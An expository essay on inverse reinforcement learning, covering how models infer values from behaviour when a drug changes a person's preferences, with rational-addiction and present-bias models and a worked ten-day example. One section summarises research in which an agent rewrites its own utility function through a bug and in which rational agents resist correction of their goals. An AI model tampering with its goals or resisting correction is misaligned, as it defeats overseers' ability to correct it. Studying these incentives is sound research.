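# Inverse reinforcement learning and drug-taking that changes the taker's own preferences

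## Why a drug that changes its taker is hard for a system that learns values from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of machine learning methods that infer an agent's reward function from its observed behaviour. A reward function assigns a number to each outcome or action to represent how much the agent values it. Ordinary reinforcement learning works in the other direction, starting with a reward function and searching for the behaviour that earns the most reward. The computer scientist Stuart Russell posed the IRL problem in 1998, and in 2000 he and Andrew Ng published algorithms for it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*.

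Some researchers hope that machines could use inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) to learn human values from what people choose. This is difficult when a person takes a drug that lastingly changes what he wants, perhaps for reasons that his own values do not support. His behaviour before and after the drug points to two different sets of values. Standard IRL allows for only one set, so whoever builds the model has to decide how to represent him.

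### From choices to a reward function

IRL describes an agent's circumstances as a Markov decision process. A state describes the agent's situation at one moment, and an action is something the agent can do there. Transition probabilities give the chance of each next state after each action. Steinhardt and Evans, in an online post on the pitfalls of IRL, give the example of a driver. The states are the possible positions of the car, the actions are the signals to the steering wheel and brake, and the transition probabilities describe how the car responds. A policy is the rule for what the agent does in each state. The observer knows the states, actions and transition probabilities, and tries to infer the reward function from a list of what the agent did in which state.

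Observed behaviour rarely determines a single reward function. Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy, because any given policy is the best one under a large set of reward functions. If everything has a reward of zero, for example, every policy is the best one. More recently, Skalse and Abate, in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential Discounting*, call the reward "partially identifiable", meaning that the data, given the model, only partly determine it.

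Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, responded by giving every candidate reward function a probability instead of picking one. Their method applies Bayes' theorem:

P(R | D) ∝ P(R) × P(a₁ | s₁, R) × P(a₂ | s₂, R) × … × P(aₙ | sₙ, R)

Here D is the list of observed choices, and ∝ means "is proportional to". The prior P(R) is the probability the observer gives to the reward function R before seeing any choices. Each further factor is the probability that an agent with reward function R would choose action aᵢ in state sᵢ. Probability shifts toward reward functions that make the observed choices likely and away from the others.

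To fill in those factors the observer needs an assumption about how rewards turn into choices. The usual one is noisy rationality, also called Boltzmann rationality, on which the probability of an action is proportional to the exponential of its value:

P(a | s, R) = exp(α Q(s, a, R)) / Σ exp(α Q(s, a′, R))

Q(s, a, R) is the total reward that the agent can expect from taking action a in state s and choosing as well as possible afterwards, usually with a discount on later rewards. The sum runs over all the actions a′ open to the agent. α sets how reliable the agent is. At α = 0 it chooses at random, and as α grows without limit it always takes the best action. Suppose there are two actions, one worth 1 more than the other, and α = 1. The agent then picks the better action about 73 per cent of the time, or about 95 per cent if the gap is 3. The model therefore assumes that the agent makes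 small mistakes more often than large ones.

*Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) lists uses of the assumption in economics and psychology as well as AI, and *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still calls it the standard model.

### Why learn values this way

People are bad at writing down their values, which is the obvious alternative to having a system learn them from behaviour. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats a textbook example of a vacuum robot rewarded for cleaning up dirt. The robot's best policy is to dump the dirt and clean it up again, over and over. Behaviour is evidence of what people want that does not depend on anyone stating it correctly, and there is a great deal of it. Steinhardt and Evans point out that any record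 of human behaviour is a potential source of data, from social network logs to history books, though they think current techniques would struggle to use most of it.

Ramachandran and Amir argue that a reward function describes a task more compactly and portably than a policy copied directly from people's behaviour. When the environment changes, a machine that has the reward function can compute a new policy, whereas a copied policy may no longer work.

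The machine is meant to serve the person's desires, not adopt them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues remark that if it learns that someone wants coffee in the morning, it should fetch coffee rather than come to want coffee itself. This is sensible enough for coffee, but a machine that infers in the same way that someone wants a drug will fetch the drug.

### What the method takes for granted

Ramachandran and Amir assume that the agent tries to maximise its total reward according to R and that its policy is stationary, meaning that it does not change with time or in response to what the agent did earlier. The formula above depends on the second assumption, because an observer may multiply the probabilities of separate choices only if, given R, each choice is drawn independently from the same policy. In tests on random problems with 10 to 1,000 states, their method recovered rewards more accurately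 than Ng and Russell's algorithm did. The simulated agents were imperfect (one had not finished learning, and the other planned only a limited number of steps ahead), but each had one reward function throughout.

Later work also assumed that the reward function is fixed. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define the human's reward parameters as static, while the state of the world changes. *Kernel Density Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes an agent with a stationary policy and a "fixed but unknown" reward function. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) found that alignment techniques of the time, well beyond IRL, generally modelled a person's preferences with a single static reward function, even though people's preferences change.

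A modeller can try to keep the reward function fixed by adding "dependent on the drug" to the state. The same function can then give the drug a low value in one state and a high value in the other. This makes the mathematics work again, but it leaves open whether the high value deserves the same respect as the low one. Carroll and colleagues make a similar point about their own models.

Noisy rationality also treats mistakes as random and equally likely on any day. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) object that human errors are more systematic than this. They mention someone who smokes every day but wishes to quit and regrets each cigarette. A model could predict this person's behaviour very well and still be wrong about what the person values. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, has compiled a longer list of irrationalities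 that are not noise.

A planner is the process, rational or not, that turns a reward function into a policy. Armstrong's *Using the (p,R) model to detect over-writing human values* models a person as a planner p paired with a reward R. Noisy rationality is one of many possible planners. An observer who does not know the smoker's planner can explain the smoking as a taste for cigarettes or as a defect in the planner, and impossibility theorems show that behaviour alone cannot settle such questions.

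### Three events in one record

Taking such a drug is a self-modification, an action by which an agent changes its own later preferences or way of choosing. The person's original values are the reward function he had before the drug changed it. The change is irrecoverable if those values never again guide his behaviour.

A record of drug use mixes three events, and they are evidence of different things.

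A person's decision to start taking a drug is evidence about his values before the drug changed them, but only when combined with an assumption about how well he was planning at the time. Economists looking at the same first dose can disagree about that assumption. *Addiction, Cognition, and the Visceral Brain* describes some analysts who think people are mostly rational and so favour leaving them alone, and others who think people have basic problems of self-control and so favour strong government measures.

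While the drug is changing the person, nobody is choosing anything, so an observer of choices has nothing to record. Explaining the change falls to other sciences, which offer more than one account. *Addiction from a Computational Perspective* (2021), a textbook chapter, sorts past models into economic, homeostatic and reinforcement-learning ones. In the economic models, drugs are goods with feedback properties that make them overvalued. In the homeostatic models, a drug moves one of the body's set-points, and the person then needs the drug to reach the new level. In the reinforcement-learning models, the drug hijacks the process by which people learn what is worth doing. The differences matter for IRL because a shifted set-point looks like a new need, and so arguably like a change in the reward function, while hijacked learning looks more like damage to the planner, with the reward function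 unchanged.

Choices made after the drug has changed its taker are usually most of the data, and they are the hardest to interpret. Steinhardt and Evans imagine Bob, a long-term smoker who would keep smoking even if a treatment always worked. He may be in denial about his health, or he may expect to relapse whatever he does. The theory that Bob values smoking predicts his behaviour across a wide range of circumstances, but they deny that this shows he values it, and they think an AI system assisting him should not offer him cigarettes at random moments. People judge such cases from their experience of addiction, they say, and this kind of insight is hard to formalise in a model. It is also open to dispute, because someone who thinks Bob simply likes smoking can predict his behaviour just as well.

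### The ten-day record

A small invented example lets us compare different ways of handling the problem numerically. A man can take a drug on each of ten days.

| Days | Pleasure of a first dose | What he does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 2 | Abstains |
| 4 | 3 | Takes his first dose |
| 5 to 10 | (already dependent) | Takes the drug every day |

On day 4 an unforeseen event, such as a party, raises the pleasure of a first dose from 2 to 3. If he had foreseen it, he might have been abstaining on days 1 to 3 to wait for a better moment. After the first dose he is permanently dependent.

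Starting also leads to dependence, and by his original values everything that follows from dependence adds up to a later total loss L. This loss is the same whichever day he starts, so day 3 and day 4 differ only in the pleasure on offer. The size of L is left open because treatments of the case differ on it.

Now suppose that an observer notes only whether the man took the drug each day, and fits the simplest model to the result: a fixed reward and no look-ahead. Taking the drug has a constant value w, abstaining has the value 0, and later consequences do not enter. With α = 1, noisy rationality makes the odds of taking the drug on any day e^w to 1. If p is the corresponding probability, the probability of the whole record is

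p⁷ × (1 − p)³

since there are seven takings and three refusals. This expression is largest at p = 0.7. The odds are then 7 to 3, and so w = ln(7/3), or about 0.85. On this model the man likes the drug.

To compare two reward functions, an observer needs only the ratio of their probabilities, as *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* (2024) notes. With equal priors, the record makes a liking of 0.85 about 30 times as probable as a dislike of the same size, but only about 2.3 times as probable as indifference. The figure of 0.85 also depends on α. At α = 2, the same record gives a liking half as large.

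More data of the same kind makes the estimate worse. If the man carries on for a year, the observer has 362 takings and 3 refusals, and the estimate rises to ln(362/3), or about 4.8. The three refusals now hardly count. The estimate has risen because he stayed dependent, not because he came to like the drug more in any sense that the example specifies.

The fit also ignores the order of events. Multiplication gives the same result in any order, so each of the 120 ways of arranging seven takings and three refusals over ten days yields exactly 0.85. In the record, every refusal comes before every taking, which is the clearest sign that something happened to the man around day 4. A steady liking of 0.85 describes him badly both before and after that day, since it gives three refusals in a row a chance of under 3 per cent and six takings in a row a chance of about 12 per cent.

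So the simple model needs replacing, and there are at least four ways to read the record instead.

1. The man chose rationally throughout: he had a conditional reward, a single reward function that values the drug differently before and after the change, and on day 4 the pleasure was worth the loss.
2. His values stayed fixed and starting was a mistake, for example through present bias, which means giving all later outcomes less weight than immediate ones, so that plans are abandoned when the moment comes.
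3. The drug overwrote his original values, as forced heroin does in Armstrong's *Heroin model AI manipulates unmanipulatable reward*, and his later behaviour no longer depends on them.
4. His meta-preferences, meaning his own preferences about which preferences or which ways of choosing to have, decide which of his choices express his values.

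## The view that the drug-taker chose rationally

The man in the ten-day record may have taken the drug expecting one dose to leave him dependent. On this view, he judged that the pleasure of the party outweighed everything that would follow. He abstained on days 1 to 3 because the pleasure of an ordinary day did not. He made no mistake, and his values were the same on day 10 as on day 1.

The standard version of this view comes from economics. In *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, Becker and Murphy (1988) claim that addictions, even strong ones, are usually rational. They mean that the addict follows a consistent plan to maximise his utility (the economist's counterpart of reward) over time, and that his preferences stay the same throughout.

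### How past use raises present use

In Becker and Murphy's model, a person's utility at any moment is u(y, c, S). Here c is his consumption of the addictive good, y is his consumption of everything else, and S is a stock that sums up his past use of the addictive good. Use adds to the stock and time wears it away:

dS/dt = c − δS

The decay rate δ sets how fast the physical and mental effects of past use fade. Suppose a man takes 10 units a day and half of the stock disappears each day. On successive days his stock is 10, 15, 17.5 and so on, approaching 20. If he then stops, it halves every day.

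If the drug is harmful, a larger stock lowers his utility, may lower his earnings, and makes the same dose satisfy him less than it used to. But it also raises the drug's marginal utility, which is what he gains by taking a little more. A heavy user can therefore be worse off than if he had never started and still gain more from an extra dose than a beginner would.

The rise in marginal utility is not enough to make an addict of someone who looks ahead. He knows that today's dose adds to tomorrow's stock, and he counts the future harm as part of the price of the dose. That part of the price rises as the stock grows. Past use raises his present use only if the drug's growing appeal outweighs its growing price. When utility is a quadratic function, this condition is

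(σ + 2δ) α_cs > −α_ss

α_cs measures how much the stock raises the marginal utility of the drug, −α_ss measures how quickly the harm from extra stock increases, and σ is the rate at which the person discounts the future. The inequality holds more easily for people who discount heavily and for drugs whose effects fade fast.

If past use raises present use strongly enough, there is a critical level of stock. Use falls to zero if the stock is below that level and grows if it is above, perhaps until it settles at a high level. A temporary event can push someone past the critical level. Becker and Murphy mention teenagers under peer pressure and soldiers under extraordinary stress in Vietnam, though they add that most of the addicted veterans gave up drugs after coming home. The party on day 4 is such an event in the ten-day record.

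### Stable tastes in a changed state

Becker and Murphy describe all this as a change in the person's state. The function u stays the same, and only S, one of its inputs, changes. A man wants water more after a long run than before it, and nobody concludes that the run changed his values. Becker and Murphy treat the heavy user's appetite for the drug in much the same way. On their theory he acts on his original values throughout, so the change is always recoverable, however long his dependence lasts.

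Becker and Murphy argue that their account differs from many of its rivals in more than wording, even though someone else could describe the same behaviour as a change of tastes. In many of the rival accounts, they say, two personalities fight for control of one person, and the sober one, when in charge, joins Alcoholics Anonymous to weaken the other. In their own model, a person makes a single plan for the present and the future, so someone who expects events to raise his use later also uses more now. Economists can look for this difference in behaviour.

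The reply works against accounts with two personalities. It is weaker against the view that the drug changes a person's tastes and that the person foresees the change, because he might then plan for his future tastes just as Becker and Murphy describe.

Another difficulty for this view is that addicts are often miserable, and many say they want to stop and cannot. Becker and Murphy answer that the misery often comes first, from a divorce or a death, and makes the drug more attractive. The addict is unhappy, but he would be unhappier without the drug. They compare the addict who wants to stop to a single person who wants to marry but is unable to. He will quit when he finds a method that makes the long-term benefit worth the short-term pain, and failed attempts are normal while he is still looking. This account is coherent, but if the theory fits both contented addicts and those who beg for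 help, neither group is much evidence for it.

Becker and Murphy's notion of rationality is also weaker than it sounds, because it allows people to discount the future at any rate. Even someone who ignores the future entirely counts as rational, though they ask whether he should.

### Do smokers look ahead?

Becker and Murphy's first evidence of foresight is how people responded to health news. They cite an estimate that US cigarette consumption per head had fallen by 34 per cent eleven years after the Surgeon General's 1964 report on smoking. Smoking among men aged 21 to 24 fell by over a third between 1964 and 1975, even though the young are supposed to be impatient and the harm lay decades away. People who never thought about the future would not have responded like this. Becker and Murphy concede that those who kept smoking, or who started after the news was out, might be more short-sighted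 than others. The man in the ten-day record started taking a drug, so the concession applies to him.

Prices allow a more exact test. Suppose a smoker learns that cigarettes will cost more next year. He expects to smoke less then, and part of the appeal of smoking today is that it makes next year's cigarettes more enjoyable. With fewer of them to enjoy, he has less reason to smoke now. A smoker who acts only on habit and today's price will not react until the price changes.

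Becker, Grossman and Murphy (1994), in *An Empirical Analysis of Cigarette Addiction*, looked for this effect. The usual form of their test, when the stock lasts for only one period, is the equation

c(t) = a₀ + a₁ c(t−1) + a₂ p(t) + a₃ c(t+1)

where c is consumption and p is the price. A positive a₁ means that past smoking raises present smoking. A positive a₃ means that people who are going to smoke more next year already smoke more this year, which the theory takes as a sign of planning. Past and future prices stand in for past and future consumption, so that the test does not simply pick up some unmeasured influence on all three years.

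The results tended to support the theory. Lower prices in the past and in the future both went with more smoking in the present, and the long-run response to a price change was almost twice the short-run response. An earlier paper by the same three economists had put the long-run elasticity at about 0.6, so a permanent price rise of 10 per cent would eventually cut smoking by about 6 per cent. Of these findings, only the effect of future prices bears on whether smokers look ahead. Habit alone could make the long-run response larger than the short-run one, because smoking less this year weakens the habit next year.

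Auld and Grootendorst (2004) then applied the same kind of test to milk, eggs and oranges. All three looked rationally addictive, and milk looked more addictive than cigarettes. Their simulations show that this can happen because national consumption of most things changes slowly. This year's figure is therefore close to last year's and next year's, and both help to predict it whether or not consumers plan ahead. False positives were also likely when even a small part of the variation in prices was a response to demand. They concluded that researchers will often be unable to distinguish rational addiction from ordinary persistence using time-series data.

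Dragone and Raggi (2021), in *Resolving the Milk Addiction Paradox*, blame the equation and defend the theory. An infinite number of consumption paths satisfy the standard equation, and all but one of them explode over time. Dragone and Raggi estimated the one stable path instead, which has next year's price in it but not next year's consumption:

c(t) = ρ c(t−1) + γ₁ p(t−1) + γ₂ p(t) + γ₃ p(t+1) + γ₀

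In simulated data with persistence but no planning, this equation correctly gave a γ₃ of about zero. They then went back to the Canadian figures that Auld and Grootendorst had used.

| Good | Effect of next year's price (γ₃) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Cigarettes | −0.140 | 0.015 |
| Milk | 0.285 | 0.169 |
| Eggs | 0.021 | 0.050 |
| Oranges | 0.136 | 0.120 |

Only cigarettes pass, and they pass clearly. Milk narrowly fails. Its estimate is twice the size of the one for cigarettes, but it is too imprecise, at about 1.7 standard errors from zero. The positive sign would not have disqualified it, since Dragone and Raggi allow for people who stock up before a price rise. This table seems a weak basis for a theory of human foresight, but there is better evidence.

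In *Is Addiction "Rational"?*, Gruber and Kőszegi (2001) found that the earlier results on future prices were very fragile. They used monthly data and state tax rises that had been enacted but were not yet in effect, so the future price was public knowledge. Cigarette consumption dropped after the announcements, which is good evidence that some smokers look ahead.

It is weaker evidence that they are rational in Becker and Murphy's sense. Gruber and Kőszegi also built a version of the model in which people have present bias but still respond to announced taxes, and Dragone and Raggi accept that no sharp test separates the two versions. In *Rational Addictive Behavior and Cigarette Smoking*, Chaloupka (1990) also found that younger and less educated people behaved much more myopically than older and more educated ones. All of these studies measure how much people smoke, while the hard question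 in the ten-day record is about a first dose. Someone who has never been dependent has to guess what dependence will be like, whereas a smoker can know next year's tax exactly.

### The conditional reward

In IRL, the rational view becomes a conditional reward, in which taking the drug is worth w₀ while the man is not dependent and w₁ once he is. This makes his policy stationary again, so the observer can go back to multiplying probabilities. Armstrong's heroin model also uses conditional rewards, but to describe a drug that overwrites values.

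Fitting the two values separately to the ten-day record is easy. The man was not yet dependent on days 1 to 4, and he took the drug once in those four days. With no look-ahead and α = 1, the odds of taking it are 1 to 3, so

w₀ = ln(1/3), or about −1.10

On days 5 to 10 he was dependent and took the drug all six times. If p is his probability of taking it on each of those days, the probability of what he did is p⁶, which keeps rising as p approaches 1. A liking (w₁) of 3 makes taking it six times in a row 75 per cent likely, and a liking of 5 makes it 96 per cent likely. Because a higher w₁ always fits better, no finite value fits best, and an observer who wants a finite estimate has to get it from the prior.

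The conditional reward gives the whole record a probability of up to 0.105, about 47 times the 0.0022 given by the single liking of 0.85. Some of this improvement comes from having two numbers to adjust instead of one. More importantly, someone who thinks that the drug replaced the man's values would also fit one number before the change and another after it, and would get exactly the same probability. The fit shows that something changed around day 4, but it doesn't support the claim that his tastes stayed the same.

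In the example, a first dose is pleasant, worth 2 on an ordinary day and 3 on the day of the party, so the figure of −1.10 does not indicate a dislike of the drug. The fit came out negative because the model had no look-ahead, so one number had to account for both the pleasure and the later loss L.

If the man looked ahead, starting on any of days 1 to 3 was worth 2 − L to him, and never starting was worth 0. He abstained on those days, so if he chose rationally, L was at least 2. On day 4, starting was worth 3 − L, and waiting was still worth 0 because he expected later days to be ordinary. He started, so L was at most 3. Leaving aside exact ties, a rational starter must have had L between 2 and 3.

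This range assumes that he made no slips. If he is noisily rational with α = 1, the L that makes his first four choices most probable is about 3.4, which would make the first dose a small mistake. If he is more reliable, with α = 4, the best estimate is about 2.7, which would make the first dose worth it. Whether a standard IRL model implies that he was right to start therefore depends on α, which measures how reliably he chooses and has nothing to do with drugs.

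The L in this calculation is also the loss as he counted it. If dependence causes him a total loss of 10, but he discounts the later years so steeply that he counts it as only 2.5 now, he will make the same choices. Becker and Murphy would call him rational, because their theory treats the discounting as part of what he wants. A system that learned his values this way would learn to neglect his future as much as he does.

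### What a rational agent does when it can change its goals

On the rational view, a person could foresee that taking a drug will change what he wants and choose to take it anyway. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) worked out mathematically whether an idealised rational agent would make this kind of choice. They had artificial agents in mind, since a machine might one day be able to rewrite its own goals.

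In their model, each action has two parts. One part acts on the world, and the other picks the utility function (or the policy) that the agent will have at the next step. The agent can make any such modification at any time. Everitt and colleagues then compare three ways in which it might work out the value of an action:

Hedonistic: Q = E[u_next + γ V(π)]

Ignorant: Q = E[u_now + γ V(π)]

Realistic: Q = E[u_now + γ V(π_next)]

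E is the expected value given the agent's beliefs, u_now and u_next are its utility functions before and after the modification, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. V is the value of what comes later, which depends on the policy the agent expects to follow. Its present policy is π, and its policy after the modification is π_next. The hedonistic agent scores each later step by the utility function it will have at that step, while the other two score every step by their present utility function.

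A hedonistic agent has a strong incentive to change its goals. Suppose that utility at each step runs from 0 to 1. An agent that gives itself a utility function that always equals 1 will collect the maximum possible total, 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 if γ = 0.9. Everitt and colleagues imagine an agent meant to win at chess through a text interface. It discovers a bug that lets it type in a new utility function, permanently sets its utility to 1, and has no further reason to play well.

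An ignorant agent judges the future by its present goals but predicts that it will keep behaving as it does now. It therefore sees no difference between modifying itself and leaving itself alone, and may accidentally do itself serious damage.

A realistic agent also judges by its present goals, but it predicts what it will actually do after the change. If the chess agent were realistic, it would foresee that its future self would stop trying to win, so it would leave the bug alone. Everitt and colleagues prove that after a realistic agent modifies itself, it will still act as well, by its original utility function, as it would have without the modification. If a modification would lead to worse choices in a situation that might arise, the agent could expect to do better by taking the same action in the world and keeping its present policy, so an agent that chooses optimally will never pick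 that modification. The result holds for every optimal policy, whereas earlier work had shown only that some optimal policy leaves itself unmodified.

So of the three agents, only the realistic one reliably avoids changes that are harmful by its own values. The theorem therefore seems to imply that if the drug-taker foresaw the change and judged it by the values he had at the time, he should have refused the drug.

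But the proof relies on the agent being able to take the same action without the modification, and the man cannot have the pleasure of the first dose without the dependence. A realistic agent will accept a harmful change if what comes with it is good enough, which on day 4 means if L is below 3. If someone had offered him the same pleasure from a harmless drug, he should have taken that drug instead. The theorem therefore allows for a rational drug-taker, but only one who regards the change in himself as a harm.

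In Becker and Murphy's model, a dose changes the stock S but not the utility function, so the man's present and future utility functions are identical and his goals have not changed. Everitt and colleagues' question comes up only if dependence alters the function itself. A modeller can usually write the same behaviour either way, so whether the question comes up depends on how the modeller describes the dose.

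### What the first dose is evidence of

The man's three refusals are the best evidence in the record for the rational view. An ignorant agent would have started on day 1, since it sees a pleasure worth 2 and no downside. A hedonistic agent would have too, if it expected its dependent self to be glad of the drug. The man refused, so unless he abstained by chance, he saw some downside to starting and judged it by the values he had then.

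It does not follow that he knew the full loss. If the true loss was 10 but he believed it was 2.5, he would have abstained for three days and started on the fourth, exactly as he did. He could also have known it was 10, resolved every day to stay away from the drug, and given in at the party because of present bias or some other kind of momentary weakness.

When the man took the drug, he therefore accepted the losses it would bring, did not foresee them, or did not act on his values. If he accepted them, his choice on day 4 shows that he valued the pleasure more than everything he would lose, and a machine that serves him has no grounds to treat the first dose as a mistake. If he misjudged the losses, his choice shows what he expected but little about what he would have wanted with better information. If he gave in against his own judgement, the three refusals are a better guide to his values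 than the dose.

Watching him for longer would not help much. Everitt and colleagues note that realistic agents resist attempts to correct their goals, even when the goals were wrong to begin with. If the drug did change what the man wants, he will now judge any treatment by his new goals and has the same reason to refuse it. He would refuse it on day 10 whether he had started taking the drug knowing its effects, without knowing them, or against his will.

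## The view that values stay fixed and the choice was a mistake

The man in the ten-day record may have had the same values throughout and chosen badly on day 4. By those values, the harm of dependence outweighed the benefit of the party. He took the drug anyway, perhaps because he gave the later harm too little weight or did not believe it would happen. On this view, a machine that serves him should learn the values behind his three refusals and treat the first dose as an error.

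### Inferring a bias together with a reward

Standard IRL fixes the planner in advance, usually as noisy rationality, and then looks for the reward function. An observer who wants to allow for systematic mistakes can give the planner some unknown numbers of its own, such as how steeply the person discounts the future, and infer them along with the reward:

P(R, θ | D) ∝ P(R) × P(θ) × P(D | R, θ)

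This is Bayes' theorem as before, where θ stands for the planner's unknowns. A reward function under which the drug is bad can now have a high posterior probability even if the person keeps taking it, as long as a plausible bias would lead them to do so.

Random noise cannot play this role, because it pushes people in every direction equally. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a graduate student who loses sleep over a deadline and then misses it. She may have wanted to finish earlier and underestimated the work, or wanted to finish even later and overestimated it. An observer who assumes noisy rationality has no way to choose between these explanations, but one who knows from evidence outside the record of her behavior that people tend to underestimate how long tasks take will choose the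 first.

### Present bias

Present bias is the bias that researchers most often apply to addiction. In exponential discounting, each day of delay multiplies a reward's value by the same factor, so a person who prefers one future reward to another still prefers it as the rewards get closer. Skalse and Abate point out that no other form of discounting guarantees this.

Hyperbolic discounting gives a reward at delay d the weight

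1 / (1 + kd)

where k sets how strong the discounting is. Evans and colleagues use the example of $100 or, a day later, $110. With k = 1, someone who can have the $100 now values the $110 at only 55, so he takes the $100. If the same two payments are 30 and 31 days away, he values them at about 3.2 and 3.4 and prefers to wait for the larger one. On the thirtieth day he changes his mind.

Quasi-hyperbolic discounting is a simpler version. It gives the present a weight of 1 and a reward d days away the weight

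β δ^d

where δ is an ordinary daily discount factor and β is a single penalty on everything that is not immediate. With β = 1 this is exponential discounting, and with β below 1 the person has present bias. The ten-day record needs only the penalty, so δ can be 1, and b will stand for β.

Two people who discount the same way may still behave differently, because they predict their own future choices differently. A naive agent assumes its future self will weigh the options as it does now, from a distance. A sophisticated agent knows its future self will be tempted when the moment comes, and plans around that. Most people are probably somewhere in between.

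### The walk past the donut shop

Evans and colleagues built both kinds of agent into an IRL model. Each agent has a utility function, beliefs about the world, a discount constant k, a noise level α, and a type, which is naive, sophisticated or non-discounting. The model starts with uniform priors on all of these and computes how probable each combination on a grid is, given what the agent did.

Their main example is a walk to lunch. Alice takes the shortest route to a vegetarian cafe, passes a donut shop on the way and eats there instead. Suppose that a donut is worth 10 to her, that the cafe is worth 20, and that k = 1. If the shop is 4 steps away and the cafe 6, then at the start she values the donut at 10/5 = 2 and the cafe at 20/7, or about 2.9, so she heads for the cafe. At the door of the shop, she values the donut at the full 10 and the cafe, still 2 steps away, at 20/3, or about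 6.7, so she goes in. Alice is naive, so she did not predict this switch when she set out.

Beth has the same tastes but is sophisticated. She knows that the short route ends in a donut, which she values at 2. An 8-step detour avoids the shop and leads to the cafe, which she values at 20/9, or about 2.2, so she takes the detour.

Under the model, Alice's walk implies that either her choices are very noisy or she is naive. If she is naive, she must value the cafe enough more than the donut to set out for it, but not enough to resist the donut. Beth's detour is more ambiguous. If a noodle shop along her route is closed, she may have been avoiding temptation, or she may have wanted noodles and not known the shop was closed.

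The model can also infer that someone prefers what she chooses less often. In one example, an agent goes to the donut shop twice and the cafe once, and the model gives a probability of 0.59 that she prefers the cafe. A model without time inconsistency infers that she prefers donuts and has to treat the cafe trip as noise.

Evans and colleagues then asked people to judge the same walks. In the first experiment, 120 people saw earlier outings in which the agent favoured the cafe, then one of the two walks. They rated four explanations on a scale from 1 to 3, and rated giving in to temptation highest for Alice's walk and avoiding temptation highest for Beth's. In the second experiment, 31 people explained a version of Alice's walk and 40 a version of Beth's in their own words, without seeing any earlier outings. They gave false beliefs and plain preferences as explanations more often than temptation,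 and the model also ranked those explanations higher. In the third, 50 people saw the three outings, and 54 per cent thought that the agent preferred the cafe.

The 54 per cent is close to the model's 59, but its margin of error is 7 points either way, so these judges may have been evenly split. Agreement with human judges is also a limited test, because the judges could share the model's errors. Evans and colleagues make finding a better standard a priority for later work. The first two experiments do suggest that people see temptation most readily when they already know what someone prefers. In the ten-day record, the only background information about preferences is three days of refusals.

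### Nine days of putting it off

Steinhardt and Evans simulated a case in which ignoring the bias leads an observer to misjudge someone's values. A woman has nine days to do a tedious task, such as writing a paper. Working lowers her utility by 1 on the day she does it, and she later receives a reward R, minus a tiny penalty for each day she waited. She does the task on the last possible day. The observer knows how much utility she loses by working and tries to infer R.

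Someone fully rational would do the task on the first day or never. A naive hyperbolic discounter might behave just as the woman does. Suppose that k = 1, the reward arrives the day after the work, and R = 2.5. If we ignore the tiny penalty, working today is worth −1 + 2.5/2 = 0.25 to her. Working tomorrow is worth more, at −1/2 + 2.5/3, or about 0.33, so she waits. She makes the same comparison every morning until the last day, when she can no longer wait and does the task because 0.25 is more than the zero she would get from not doing it.

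Steinhardt and Evans compared two observers of a woman who put off writing a paper. The first assumed that she acted optimally apart from random noise. After six days of delay, this observer was very confident that R, her reward for finishing, was too small to justify the work, meaning that she did not care about the paper. When she finally wrote it, the observer attributed the whole sequence to heavy noise and returned to roughly its initial estimate, having learned almost nothing from nine days of data. The second observer allowed for the possibility that she discounted hyperbolically, and never became confident that she did not care.

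### The first dose as a mistake

Now apply present bias to the ten-day record. If the man gives the later loss L a weight of b, then on days 1 to 3 starting is worth 2 − bL to him. He abstained, so bL was at least 2. On day 4 starting was worth 3 − bL, and he started, so bL was at most 3. Therefore

2/b ≤ L ≤ 3/b

With b = 1, L falls in the rational range of 2 to 3. With b = 0.5, the range is 4 to 6, so by his own values, with later losses at full weight, starting left him between 1 and 3 worse off. If b is below 2/3, the smallest possible L is greater than 3, and the dose must have been a mistake.

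A false belief has the same effect. Suppose he weighted the future properly but thought the loss had only a probability q. He then acted on an expected loss of qL, so L was between 2/q and 3/q. If he thought the chance was one in four and the loss was in fact certain, L was between 8 and 12. Psychologists have long modelled people as planning sensibly on beliefs that may be false. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review, covers this work alongside IRL. Steinhardt and Evans mention someone who takes a drug widely known to be ineffective. He may think it works, he may have picked up the wrong pill, or he may want the side effects, and each explanation implies something different about his values.

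We can infer only the product of the weight and the loss, L, from the record. A man with a loss of 2.5 and no bias would make exactly the choices in the record, and so would one with a loss of 5 and b = 0.5 or one with a loss of 10 and q = 0.25. Skalse and Abate prove that this kind of problem is general for people who do not discount exponentially. Outside information can help. If we estimate from other evidence that L is 5, and his beliefs were accurate, then b must lie between 0.4 and 0.6. But L is the loss by the man's own values, and a doctor can measure only part of it.

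Calling b a bias also requires an assumption that we can't infer from his choices. Becker and Murphy would count the same b as part of his preferences. The usual argument for calling it a bias is that he would reject it himself if he decided in advance. To support that argument, we need a case in which he can see the temptation coming.

### If he had known about the party

Suppose L = 5 and b = 0.5, and the man knows on day 1 that the party is on day 4. On day 1, the dose at the party is worth 0.5 × (3 − 5) = −1 to him, because the pleasure and the loss are both in the future and get the same weight. At the party, it is worth 3 − 0.5 × 5 = 0.5, because the pleasure is now immediate. So if he arrives at the party without having started, he will start.

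If he is naive, he does not expect this. On day 1 he compares starting at once, worth 2 − 2.5 = −0.5, with never starting, worth 0, so he plans never to start. He makes the same plan on days 2 and 3 and breaks it on day 4.

If he is sophisticated, we have to work backwards from the party:

1. On day 3 he knows that he will give in the next day, which from here is worth −1. Starting now is worth −0.5, so on day 3 he would start.
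2. On day 2 he knows that he would start on day 3, which from here is worth 0.5 × (2 − 5) = −1.5. Starting now is again worth −0.5, so he would start on day 2.
3. On day 1 the comparison is the same, −0.5 against −1.5, and he starts.

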